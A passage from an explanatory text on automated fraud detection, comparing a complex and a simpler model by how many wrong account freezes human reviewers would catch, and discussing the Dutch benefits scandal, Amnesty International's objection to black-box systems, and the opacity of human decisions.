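The choice depends partly on whether reviewers catch more errors when they can follow the model. Suppose the company's complex model makes 30 wrong freezes among 1,000, and reviewers catch a third of them, leaving 20 in place. A simpler model stops just as much fraud but makes 50 wrong freezes, so reviewers would have to catch 60% of them to leave the same 20. Clearer reasons might make that possible, but the experiment with New York flats is a warning against assuming it. The company should test both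 arrangements before accepting a less accurate model to improve oversight.

The more drastic option is not to automate the decision. Amnesty International wants the Dutch government to stop using black-box systems in high-risk areas such as the detection of benefit fraud. The argument for having a person decide from the start is strong when a family can lose its home because of a wrong decision that nobody can explain. This takes longer and adds salaries, but it means someone can answer the family's questions.

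But human decisions can also be opaque and discriminatory. In the Dutch case, officials searched their databases by nationality without any help from the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. A person can also give a respectable reason for a decision she made on other grounds, and it is much harder to test her than a model by changing the applicant's surname and repeating the decision.

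The payment company can choose differently for different actions. It could let the complex model trigger milder measures, such as holding a transfer for a day, but freeze an account that receives wages only if an analyst can point to evidence she has checked herself. Thieves would gain time while she looked for that evidence.
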